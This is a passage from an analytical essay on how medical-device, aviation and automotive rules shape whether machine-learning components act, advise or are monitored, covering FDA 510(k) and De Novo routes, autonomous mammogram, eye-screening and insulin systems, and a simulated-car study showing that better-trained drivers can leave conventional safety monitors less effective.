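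Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a decision could do, whether or not a clinician makes it, so greater autonomy need not raise the class. In June 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a Class IIb certificate for software that reads tomosynthesis (3D mammography) images. Three months later it received another Class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The second certificate shows that at least one notified body accepts Class IIb for such software, although one could argue for Class III because a missed cancer can kill.

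Products in the same class may still need different evidence, because the notified body has to decide whether the clinical data support each product's stated purpose. Vara attributes its certificate more to a safety layer around the model than to the model itself, much as carmakers justify a machine-learned driving system by pointing to the checks on it. Constantin also points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode from the autonomous one. The certificate is therefore better evidence of what a European maker can get approved than of how many cancers the autonomous mode misses.

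A notified body must assess all software in Class IIa or above, so any of the four versions could also meet the AI Act's third-party assessment condition. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, medical device law doesn't single out a protective purpose.

### How a 510(k) preserves an earlier role

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of US device law, the maker picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, as long as the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

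If there is no suitable predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request. FDA decides whether special controls would make the risk acceptable, and if so it creates a new device type in Class I or II. The first device becomes a predicate for others. The company that introduces a new role therefore has to establish it through De Novo, and its competitors can follow with a 510(k).

Few makers of AI devices seek authorisation without a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 84 of the 86 AI devices that FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026 used the 510(k) route, which requires a predicate. One of the two De Novos, which don't, was neuropacs, which looks for patterns in brain scans that are associated with Parkinson's disease and two similar conditions. FDA limited it to supplementing a neurologist's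 assessment and other tests. A competitor can use neuropacs as a predicate if it accepts the same limit, but not if its software gives the diagnosis by itself, even if that software is more accurate.

An older role can also still shape a product's details. Innolitics describes a chest X-ray product from Lunit that flags a suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs and reorders the worklist. The product does not show where in the image the suspected problem is, although the network presumably relies on that area. Showing the location would help the radiologist, but the product would then no longer fit the triage type.

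Triage software can harm patients even though it removes no cases from the queue. Suppose each X-ray takes ten minutes to read and a patient with a collapsed lung is fifth in line, so the wait is 40 minutes. If the software misses the collapsed lung and moves six patients from behind this one to the front, the wait becomes 100 minutes. The patient still gets normal care, which the definition of triage software describes as the default for every case, but gets it an hour later.

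The Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt radiology software for triage, detection and diagnosis from 510(k) review under certain conditions, and FDA refused in April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that FDA considered experience with software in one role insufficient for another, because testing whether software finds lesions takes different methods from testing whether it scores them correctly. Under one product code, FDA had put every submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies that made these submissions already had a similar product on the market.

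The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. FDA disagreed, because a radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. I find this convincing, but it creates a problem for FDA's lighter treatment of advisory software, which makes most sense if clinicians can catch the software's mistakes. Here FDA says they often can't do so in time. The requirement to test radiologists together with the software helps, because it measures how well they perform together instead of assuming that radiologists will catch the mistakes.

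### Decision support outside device law

Some advisers avoid device law altogether. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that meets four conditions, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out for FDA:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern of such signals.
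2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The mammogram network fails the first condition under all four of its claims because it analyses an image. A short conventional program that detects an irregular heartbeat in an ECG also fails it. A large neural network that reads a patient's record and lists treatment options might meet all four conditions. The exclusion depends on the input and the clinician's role, not on whether the software learned its behaviour.

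The fourth condition is still harder for a learned component to meet. FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, which data it used, and what is missing or unusual in the individual patient's data. A maker can describe the training data and test results for an opaque network, but explaining why the network recommended one drug for a particular patient is harder than pointing to the line in a guideline a conventional program followed.

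### The guidance of 2022 and 2026

FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but a maker who ignores it risks selling an unauthorised device.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails it, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
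| Automation bias | A factor under the third condition | A factor under the fourth condition |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third condition | Fail the fourth condition, with most of the language under the third removed |

The change on single recommendations is the most useful one for makers. Under the old approach, software that recommended only one antibiotic was a device, so makers had a reason to add other options even if no sensible doctor would choose them. FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if the antibiotic is the only appropriate choice. The software is still legally a device, so a later FDA could resume enforcement without action by Congress. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

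Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. FDA still considers automation bias and urgency under the fourth condition, so JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* goes too far when it interprets their removal from the earlier discussion as an expansion of what software can do without becoming a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) more accurately concludes that FDA's overall approach to time-critical decisions is unchanged, and adds that FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

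The new examples show that a small change in input can change how FDA treats software. FDA will not enforce device rules for software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a diagnosis, provided the radiologist reviews and finalises the summary. If the same software analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device. Aidoc's First Read is a device because it analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text. FDA gave it breakthrough device designation, which brings more contact with the agency and faster review but does not authorise sales (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software in November.

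### Alarms and slower advisers

Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA oversight. If it uses the same information to predict the risk over the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device, even if both versions use the same type of network and are equally accurate.

The difference is how much time the doctor has. With a forecast that covers several years, the doctor can look at the inputs, order another test and discuss treatment at the next appointment, but a forecast for tomorrow may have to be acted on at once. FDA expects automation bias to be stronger under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

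Many monitors also fail the first condition. A monitor usually has to measure something repeatedly, and FDA regards repeated measurements as a pattern. For example, it treats glucose sensor readings taken every 30 minutes as a pattern, but a single blood glucose result as medical information. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen to warn of a patient's decline fails for this reason and because the warning is urgent. FDA acknowledges a continuum between one measurement and continuous monitoring in the guidance it reissued on 29 January, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

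As a result, a hospital can often get machine learning software that advises on slow decisions without FDA review, while software that monitors for emergencies needs authorisation. Machinery rules are also stricter for protective components, but FDA's distinction has a different basis, which is whether the clinician has time to check the software. That is reasonable to consider, but it is a poor measure of danger. Bad advice on chemotherapy can kill a patient over several months, and an oncologist with plenty of time may still accept it. A missed case might do little harm if the alarm only supplements normal checks.

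An alarm that counts as a medical device is still allowed, but someone outside the company reviews the evidence first. For a sepsis alarm, that review seems worth the delay, because nurses may well come to rely on the alarm's silence as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

### Closed-loop insulin

A closed-loop insulin system delivers insulin without a clinician approving each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The controller has the acting role in this cycle, which repeats day and night.

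US rules divide glucose software by what it does with the readings.

| Software | Role | US class |
|---|---|---|
| Organises past glucose readings without recommending treatment | Information only | I, with no 510(k) |
| Recommends changes to insulin treatment | Adviser | II |
| Calculates doses and commands the pump | Actor | II |

A device that acts therefore stays in the same class as one that advises, but its special controls are demanding. FDA created the controller type in December 2019 after a De Novo request from Tandem Diabetes Care for its Control-IQ technology. Under the Federal Register's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the maker needs clinical data from the people who will use the device, and must warn against its use in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them. A separate study has to show that ordinary users can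 operate it safely. FDA can also require the maker to collect data after sale to look for rare harms.

Other controls normally limit the controller to taking readings from sensors, and commanding pumps, that FDA has cleared for this kind of connection. The controller must also keep treatment safe when a connection fails, and store records of commands, alarms and malfunctions so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

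If the controller in Omnipod 5, a later system, receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, the pump delivers no more than the background dose programmed in advance, according to Innolitics. Switching the pump off for hours would be dangerous because people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. The background dose is roughly what an ordinary pump would deliver, so the fallback returns the patient to a treatment whose risks doctors already know.

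This fallback responds when data is missing, but not when it is wrong. If a patient's glucose is 70 mg/dL, which is already low, and the sensor reports 200, the controller may give insulin that lowers it further. A conventional limit on the dose can reduce the damage, but it doesn't detect the error. A braking rule has the same problem when it gets its distances from a faulty perception system. The main protection is restricting the controller to cleared sensors.

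FDA defines the controller by what it does, and the definition neither requires nor excludes machine learning. A maker could submit a learned controller under the same type, but would have to show that learning raises no new kinds of safety question compared with the predicate device. In FDA's *Product Classification*, the type includes controllers that only suspend insulin when glucose crosses a threshold and resume it later. Such a controller is close to a pure monitor. The same regulation therefore covers both protective and acting functions, and the clinical evidence has to fit whichever function the maker claims.

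### Autonomous eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and no eye specialist interprets them before the result comes back. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist.

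The study behind it, described in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, tested the whole procedure in realistic conditions. IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes and got four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients with a different camera, and three experts graded those images without seeing the software's results.

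Of the 819 patients the researchers could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4% against a target of 85%. It correctly cleared 89.5% of the other patients, against a target of 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the target.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. At these rates, IDx-DR misses 25 of the 200 and refers 84 patients without the disease to a specialist. About 3% of the 741 patients it clears have the disease. Its miss probability is about one in eight, which would be far too high for a car's only protection against hitting pedestrians.

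It is easier to accept here because the disease usually develops slowly, and patients with a negative result should come back for another test. But a frozen model repeats its errors, so if it misses an unusual kind of damage this year, it may miss it again next year unless the damage has become more obvious. Under the label's instructions, clinics also retest or refer anyone for whom the software gives no result, so a specialist is the fallback for images the software can't read.

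Removing the specialist's interpretation changed the evidence FDA wanted. The maker of software that assists a radiologist shows that the radiologist performs better with it, whereas the maker of IDx-DR had to show that the software was accurate by itself when operated by its intended users. FDA still put IDx-DR in Class II, so autonomous software does not automatically require premarket approval in the United States either.

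IDx-DR then became a predicate, and FDA has since found autonomous products from AEYE Health and others substantially equivalent. Innolitics notes that AEYE's study tested the software alone. The 510(k) route therefore favours whatever role already has a predicate, which is not always an advisory one. For images of the retina, that role includes deciding without a specialist. A company with an equally accurate network for mammograms would still have to establish the autonomous role for the first time.

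### Changing a learned component after authorisation

A 510(k) covers a particular version of a device, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). This is awkward for machine learning because developers can often improve a model by retraining it on more data. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review certain changes before the maker makes them. The plan describes each change, how the maker will develop and test it, and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission.

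FDA has made such a plan part of the definition of one device type, software that uses machine learning to measure things in medical images. It is one of the few US device types that the law defines partly by their use of machine learning. The type includes Caption Health's software, which FDA authorised in February 2023 for estimating the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat. The special controls require test data that are independent of the training data and include enough patients from important groups. The label must give a version history and explain how users will hear about changes.

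Testing by group matters because retraining can improve the average and still harm some patients. Suppose retraining raises the share of cases a network detects from 90% to 92%. If 5% of patients come from clinics with an older scanner, detection for them could have fallen from 90% to 60% while rising to almost 94% for everyone else. A plan that sets a target only for the average would allow this version.

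A plan might allow the mammogram network to learn from new images or work with another manufacturer's scanner. The plan should not change the intended use, so software that reorders the worklist cannot become software that clears mammograms alone. Change plans therefore make it easier to improve a learned component within its role but do little to help it move into a new one. They are also still uncommon: IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included one. FDA recommended them to Harrison.ai as a way to achieve some of what the company had petitioned for.

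### Patient outcomes for three of 1,357 devices

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an August 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health, looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers searched PubMed and followed links from the FDA's summaries to trial registrations.

Thirty-four of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Only three devices had evidence on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Just three of 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

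The other 1,354 devices may still have been tested. The special controls for mammogram software require evidence that it is accurate or improves reading, and a maker can provide this using stored images. The search could also have missed trials that FDA's summaries don't link to, and makers may have given FDA unpublished data. But the count does show that makers can nearly always reach the US market without public evidence that their devices make patients healthier. This follows from the 510(k) route, which compares a device with its predicate. If nobody tested the predicate's effect on patient outcomes, equivalence to it is not evidence that the new device improves them.

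Better detection does not always improve outcomes. A radiologist who finds more cancers with the software's help may find mostly small ones that would never have caused harm, and the patients then have surgery they did not need. Faster triage helps only if a doctor is free to treat the patient sooner.

The researchers propose prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by multi-hospital trials of at least 2,000. Nearly three-quarters of existing trials enrolled fewer than 500 patients. Even 2,000 would often be too few to detect an effect on deaths. A trial needs about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. Requiring a trial that large for every device would keep many useful ones off the market, and it makes little sense for software that only measures a heart chamber.

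It makes more sense for software that changes who gets treated or how soon, even if the software only advises. The case for requiring less of advisory software depends on clinicians using good advice and rejecting bad advice. Testing accuracy on stored images doesn't show whether they do this, and a reader study shows it only for radiologists who know that researchers are watching.

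## Whether the rules or other forces decide where learning is used

Under most of the rules described so far, a company needs less evidence for a learned component that works under a conventional check or advises a person. Companies build many such products, but they might have done so without the rules. For example, radiologists may want to keep reading images themselves, and a formula for braking distance doesn't need training data.

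Evidence that the rules make a difference could include the same technology having different roles in countries with different rules, a role spreading soon after a rule changes, or designers saying that they chose a role because of certification. None of this would be conclusive by itself, because countries also differ in other ways, such as how they pay doctors, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product it could not get to work.

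### Surveys of medical device autonomy

Medicine has the best data, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) covers 104 machine learning devices the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. Of these, 103 used the 510(k) route and 81 helped with diagnosis. The study sorts the devices by autonomy, as the same group had done for 49 devices authorised up to February 2020.

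| Level of autonomy | What the clinician does | 49 devices, to February 2020 | 104 devices, May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Confirms or approves what the device reports | 47% | 52% |
| Autonomous information | Uses the device's information, such as a measurement, to decide | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | Can act on the device's decision | 29% | 21% |

The share of devices that make decisions fell, but with samples this small the change could easily be chance.

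Most devices at the "autonomous decision" level in the earlier survey were also less independent than the name suggests. They were triage software, which leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist. The eye-screening system IDx-DR was an exception. Only two of the 49 devices carried out an action, and nearly all the others gave advice. One of the two saved an ultrasound image once the quality was good enough, and the other adjusted an X-ray machine's shutters to reduce radiation.

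The researchers judged each device's autonomy from its description and its indications for use, the official statement of what it is for. A device could count as assistive because its label included an instruction for clinicians to verify every result. A maker can add that instruction to satisfy the FDA without changing the software, and a busy clinician may ignore it. The 52% is therefore better evidence of what makers claim than of how hospitals use the devices.

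A larger study, *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025), looked at function instead of autonomy. It reviewed 1,016 authorisations, covering 736 separate devices according to Carey in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*. About 84% of the devices help to assess patients, and the rest help with treatment, such as planning surgery. The most common function, at 58%, is measuring or outlining something in the data, such as the volume of an organ. Triage accounts for 11% and predicting future events for 1.5%.

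Such shares depend heavily on how devices are categorized. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorts a later version of the same FDA list and puts only 5.7% of devices under measurement, because most devices that work with images fall under "image and signal interpretation". It reports 20.8% under measurement in Australia. The difference could reflect different rules, but the Australian list has only 125 entries, and neither figure measures how much the clinician has to check.

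With most surgical robots, the surgeon makes the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest surgery, puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon controls every movement. Another 6% can perform a whole task under supervision. These shares cover surgical robots whether or not they use machine learning.

### Devices that nobody submitted

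The surveys show that makers mostly sell advisory systems, as one would expect if the rules favoured such systems. But the surveys cannot show what makers would have sold under other rules.

Suppose 100 companies each develop a device, 52 of the devices are assistive, and FDA authorises all 100. Another 50 companies had planned autonomous devices but gave up after reading the evidence requirements. Those 50 devices would not appear on FDA's list, so the assistive share would still be 52%. Without the requirements, it might have been 35%. FDA generally does not publish applications that it rejects or that makers withdraw, and nobody records the ones that companies never write.

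The list also leaves out decision-support software that falls outside device law, including some that predicts a patient's risk several years ahead. The 1.5% figure for predictive devices may therefore be a poor measure of how much predictive software hospitals use.

Intensive care has a very different mix of devices. Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, found 36 AI devices for intensive care units on sale in the US or the EU, of which 36% were predictive. Most of the 36 are sold in the US, under the same law as the devices in the larger study. The difference probably has a lot to do with the setting, since intensive care produces a constant stream of vital signs and staff want early warning. But the FDA also requires authorisation for urgent alarms, so predictive software is most likely to appear on its list in intensive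 care.

The researchers found little sign that Europe and the US assess the same product differently, since devices authorised in both regions had similar risk classes. European products included more prediction and measurement, and American ones more triage and detection. But there were only 15 devices in the EU and 27 in the US, so a few products could change the pattern.

### Chest X-rays in Europe and the United States

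Software that writes reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist offers the best cross-country comparison. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received a European certificate for one such product, ChestLink, in 2022. ChestLink finalises reports on X-rays it classifies as normal with high certainty and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit estimates that this could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. A clinic in Kaunas that performs 110,000 chest exams a year uses ChestLink for preventive health checks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. At that volume, Oxipit's estimate would mean 16,500 to 44,000 automated reports a year.

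*AI Enters the Radiology Department* reported that Oxipit also hoped to apply to FDA after introducing ChestLink in Europe. Sectra, a Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, still listed only a European CE mark for ChestLink in *Oxipit CXR Suite* later that year. In the US, Aidoc has been developing chest X-ray software that only drafts reports for a radiologist to approve.

A British product gives more direct evidence. The company behold.ai said it received clearance in 2020 for software that diagnoses normal chest X-rays. In 2022, UK health regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision the software made, according to The Verge Today. The company was willing to sell the software as autonomous, but the requirement limited it to an advisory role. Clearance for a device may therefore not settle its role, because other rules can still require human review.

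Mammography seems to be following the same path as chest X-rays. Vara's autonomous software has a European certificate, but no equivalent device type exists in the US.

Europe also has more to gain from software that clears mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains that European screening programmes read every mammogram twice, that about 97% are normal, and that the number of radiologists is shrinking. Software that clears half of 100,000 mammograms saves 100,000 readings in such a programme, but only 50,000 where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States. A company might therefore start in Europe even if the rules were identical.

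MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022) attributes autonomy in imaging to understaffed radiology departments, not to the technology. Staff shortages help explain why hospitals want such software, but not why a British hospital in 2022 had to have a radiologist check every result.

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, so Europe is not simply more relaxed about automation. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making* examines how this right applies to medical AI. In the US, FDA authorised IDx-DR four years before ChestLink received its European certificate. American rules therefore allow autonomous diagnosis, but the first company to seek it for a new kind of image has no predicate. The lack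 of a predicate could explain much of the delay for X-rays, though no public evidence shows that this was why Oxipit stayed out of the US market.

### After the first stroke alert

If 510(k) review favours existing roles, a role should spread once FDA has accepted the first device. This happened with software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blockage of a large artery in the brain. FDA authorised the first such product through De Novo in 2018. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 85 later clearances under the same product code, held by 27 groups of manufacturers.

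The number of manufacturers is the better guide, because updates and new uses of the same product often receive their own clearance. Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries on the list but only six product names, and most of its entries are for triage software. Still, 27 manufacturers is a lot. Alshahrani also finds that later clearances under the same code are common. Of the 19 De Novo devices on the list from before 2023, 16 had at least one.

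IDx-DR also opened a 510(k) route for competitors in 2018. By June 2026, however, FDA's AI list included only eight 510(k) clearances for eye devices of any kind, not just those for autonomous screening. A predicate alone was evidently not enough to make a role popular. Autonomous screening may require more expensive studies than triage, which would be an effect of the rules. Or hospitals may have wanted stroke alerts more, since a stroke patient can lose brain tissue if treatment is delayed by even a few minutes.

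Rapid improvement in deep learning around 2018 could also explain the timing. Authorisations of AI devices in general rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Some of the 27 manufacturers would probably have developed stroke alerts even without a convenient product code, but it is less likely that so many would have chosen the same narrow role if each had needed its own De Novo request.

### Who pays, who objects and who is to blame

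American payment rules sort medical AI into roles too. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains the assistive, augmentative and autonomous categories in the coding system that US doctors use for billing. An assistive service detects relevant data but does not reduce the doctor's work.

Differences in how radiology is paid for could produce some of the same contrast between countries as differences in device law. If an insurer pays a practice for each image a radiologist interprets, the practice may lose the fee when software reports an image without a radiologist, unless the insurer also pays for autonomous reporting. The practice keeps the fee if the software only helps the radiologist read faster. A hospital that pays its radiologists a salary gains more from autonomous reporting.

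Professional resistance is harder to separate from the rules, because professions help to shape them. When Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt some radiology software from new 510(k) submissions, the American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians, surveyed its members, who warned that companies might interpret an exemption too flexibly, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. FDA then refused the petition for its own reasons. If doctors persuade a regulator to keep a human in charge, the rule has an effect, but the doctors' resistance also takes effect through it.

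According to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), Harrison.ai argued in its petition that American rules restrict what AI can do compared with Europe and Asia. The company says in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that there was broad agreement in the 48 public comments that such a gap exists. Harrison.ai would have benefited from the exemption, so its account needs some caution. The petition also concerned triage, detection and diagnosis software, all of which leaves the decision to a radiologist. It therefore shows at most that the rules limit how much advisory software can cover, not that they stop software from acting.

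Liability probably pushes in the same direction as device law. If a radiologist signs the report, a missed tumour is at least partly the radiologist's responsibility, but if the software works alone, the company has nobody to share the blame with. Companies have little reason to advertise this motive, so its absence from their public statements doesn't show that they lack it. A country that changed its liability law but not its device rules would offer a better test.

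A company's existing business also affects where it uses machine learning. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the odds of an authorisation being outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups as for large established companies, after accounting for the time period, although both faced the same regulator. Established equipment makers already sell scanners and can add a neural network that reduces image noise. Imaging also has plenty of labelled data and well-defined tasks, which would attract machine learning under almost any rules.

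In medicine, there is a fairly strong case that rules affect the role a maker claims for its product. The British requirement affected that role directly, and the spread of stroke alerts fits the incentives of the 510(k) route. The case that rules decide what the underlying network can do is much weaker, since makers can often sell the same network under several claims.

### What aircraft makers say

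Designers' own reasons are easier to find in aviation. Reliable Robotics is developing a system that can fly a small cargo aircraft from engine start to shutdown. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, told NBAA, the US business aviation association, "We don't use AI on the airplane." He said the company uses working algorithms that will meet the FAA's safety standards and existing regulations.

This comes close to giving certification as the reason, but Rose also said that no research problem remained to be solved. If conventional code can already do the job, the company has little use for a neural network whatever the FAA requires. Rose's co-founder Juerg Frefel said in Revolution.Aero's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics certification plan in full* that working within current rules lets both the company and the FAA move faster. He was talking about the whole certification plan and did not mention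 machine learning.

Wisk, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, has taken a similar position. Its *Autonomy, explained* states that autonomy "isn't artificial intelligence or machine learning" and describes the company's decision-making software as logic-driven and deterministic. Cindy Comer, its director of certification, argues in *Certifying Autonomous Air Taxis* that autonomy is ultimately hardware and software, both of which already have a well-defined certification path. Together, these statements suggest that Wisk avoids learning partly because conventional software is easier to certify, though neither says so. A newer page, *How Autonomous Flight Works*, mentions "advanced onboard intelligence", which could refer to either learned or conventional software.

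Calling a system "deterministic" doesn't show whether it uses machine learning either, because a frozen network is normally deterministic too. Autonomy Global's *AI, Data and Discipline* describes a design that relies on this, in which developers lock the trained models before flight, use them for narrow tasks such as detection, and surround them with monitors and other safeguards. Jon Hanlon of Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, told NBAA he believed that static code "leveraging machine learning" could fly an aircraft at least as safely as a person. He might have meant a frozen network, or conventional code that engineers wrote after studying what a network had learned.

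Companies have approached landing without ground equipment in different ways, which allows a closer comparison. Conventional automatic landing systems usually follow radio signals from equipment at the airport. Reliable Robotics says its system doesn't need such equipment, and the company adapted principles from existing systems for its certification plan. Airbus used cameras and machine learning instead. According to Corporate Jet Investor's *Autonomy takes off*, the Airbus demonstrator programme included about 500 flights and completed what Airbus calls the first fully automatic vision-based flight test of a commercial aircraft.

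The Airbus aircraft was a demonstrator, so the company did not have to certify the system for passenger service. That fits the idea that learning is easier to use in research than in a product that needs approval soon. But one pair of companies isn't much evidence, and their designs differ in other ways. A camera system has to recognise a runway in an image, which conventional code does badly.

Other developers are working on the certification problem. In *Vision Based Landing System*, a Flight Test Safety talk, the director of flight test at a small Airbus division discusses landing with machine learning. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly at GE, test a way of assuring learned components, using an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. These firms evidently don't regard the present rules as a permanent barrier.

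Computing limits sometimes favour learning, even in a safety function. The designers of ACAS Xu turned to neural networks because of the size of its tables, and the certification difficulties came afterwards.

EASA observed that its high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards symbolic AI, which is the most direct evidence that designers respond to the rules. Together with the makers' statements, this is moderately strong evidence that certification keeps machine learning out of critical functions in aircraft. The evidence is strongest where conventional code works well enough, as it does for much of flying, and weakest for tasks that depend on vision.

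### Cars and factory machines

Certification does not seem to decide where carmakers use learning, since companies under the same rules have different designs. In the United States, Waymo checks its learned driver with another AI-based layer, Nvidia runs a classical stack beside its learned driver, and Tesla is developing an end-to-end network. ISO 26262 makes a conventional monitor easier to justify than a learned one, but Waymo still uses a learned one.

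Where these cars use learning depends more on the task than on the rules. They all have to distinguish a child from a bollard, and nobody has written conventional code that does so reliably from camera images. Designers therefore use neural networks for perception in both the driver and the monitor. Waymo's head of onboard software cited the company's own safety bar, not a certification requirement, when he rejected pure end-to-end driving.

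Keeping a human driver in charge is easier to trace to the rules, because a failure the driver can control gets a lower ASIL. But it also leaves more of the responsibility for a crash with the driver and lets a company sell a system that cannot yet handle every situation. All three motives lead to the same design, so we can't tell from the design which of them mattered.

European driver monitoring is a clearer example. The law created the role by requiring distraction warnings, and machine learning filled it because of the nature of the task. For road vehicles, there is a strong case that rules determine which protective functions exist, but only a weak one that they determine whether the actor or the monitor uses machine learning.

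There is hardly any evidence yet on whether regulation decides where factory machines use learning, because the European rule on self-evolving safety components does not apply until January 2027. Few machines seemed to use AI for safety in 2025, but the new rule can explain that only if makers were avoiding such products before it applied. Older standards, or the fact that light curtains work, are at least as likely to be the reason.

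Makers' choices after January 2027 could help show whether the rule affects where learning is used. If it does, makers will probably move learned person detectors into advisory or productivity functions, or buy assessed detectors instead of developing their own. The effect should be much smaller if authorities decide that frozen models are not self-evolving.

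## How well automated monitors prevent harm

The standards for cars and aircraft make it easier to use a learned actor if a well-verified monitor checks what it does. The safety of this arrangement depends on the share of the actor's dangerous errors that the monitor misses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car to show that this share can rise when developers improve the actor.

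### A safer driver in a less safe car

The car drove through city traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, handled everything from perception to steering and speed. The monitor was conventional code with its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, calculated the braking distance, and triggered emergency braking if the object was too close.

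The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on 2,400 trips with different routes and amounts of traffic. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the crash by luck. The restriction also meant that false alarms could never cause an accident, so the test favours the monitor.

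| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.23 |
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.12 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

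With twice as many vehicles on the road and the monitor off, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2. With the monitor on, it crashed 18% more often. The extra training had led to about 40% fewer of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but crashes the monitor could not prevent had become more common. With the monitor on, C5 did worse than C2 at all four traffic levels, though the difference was tiny in normal traffic.

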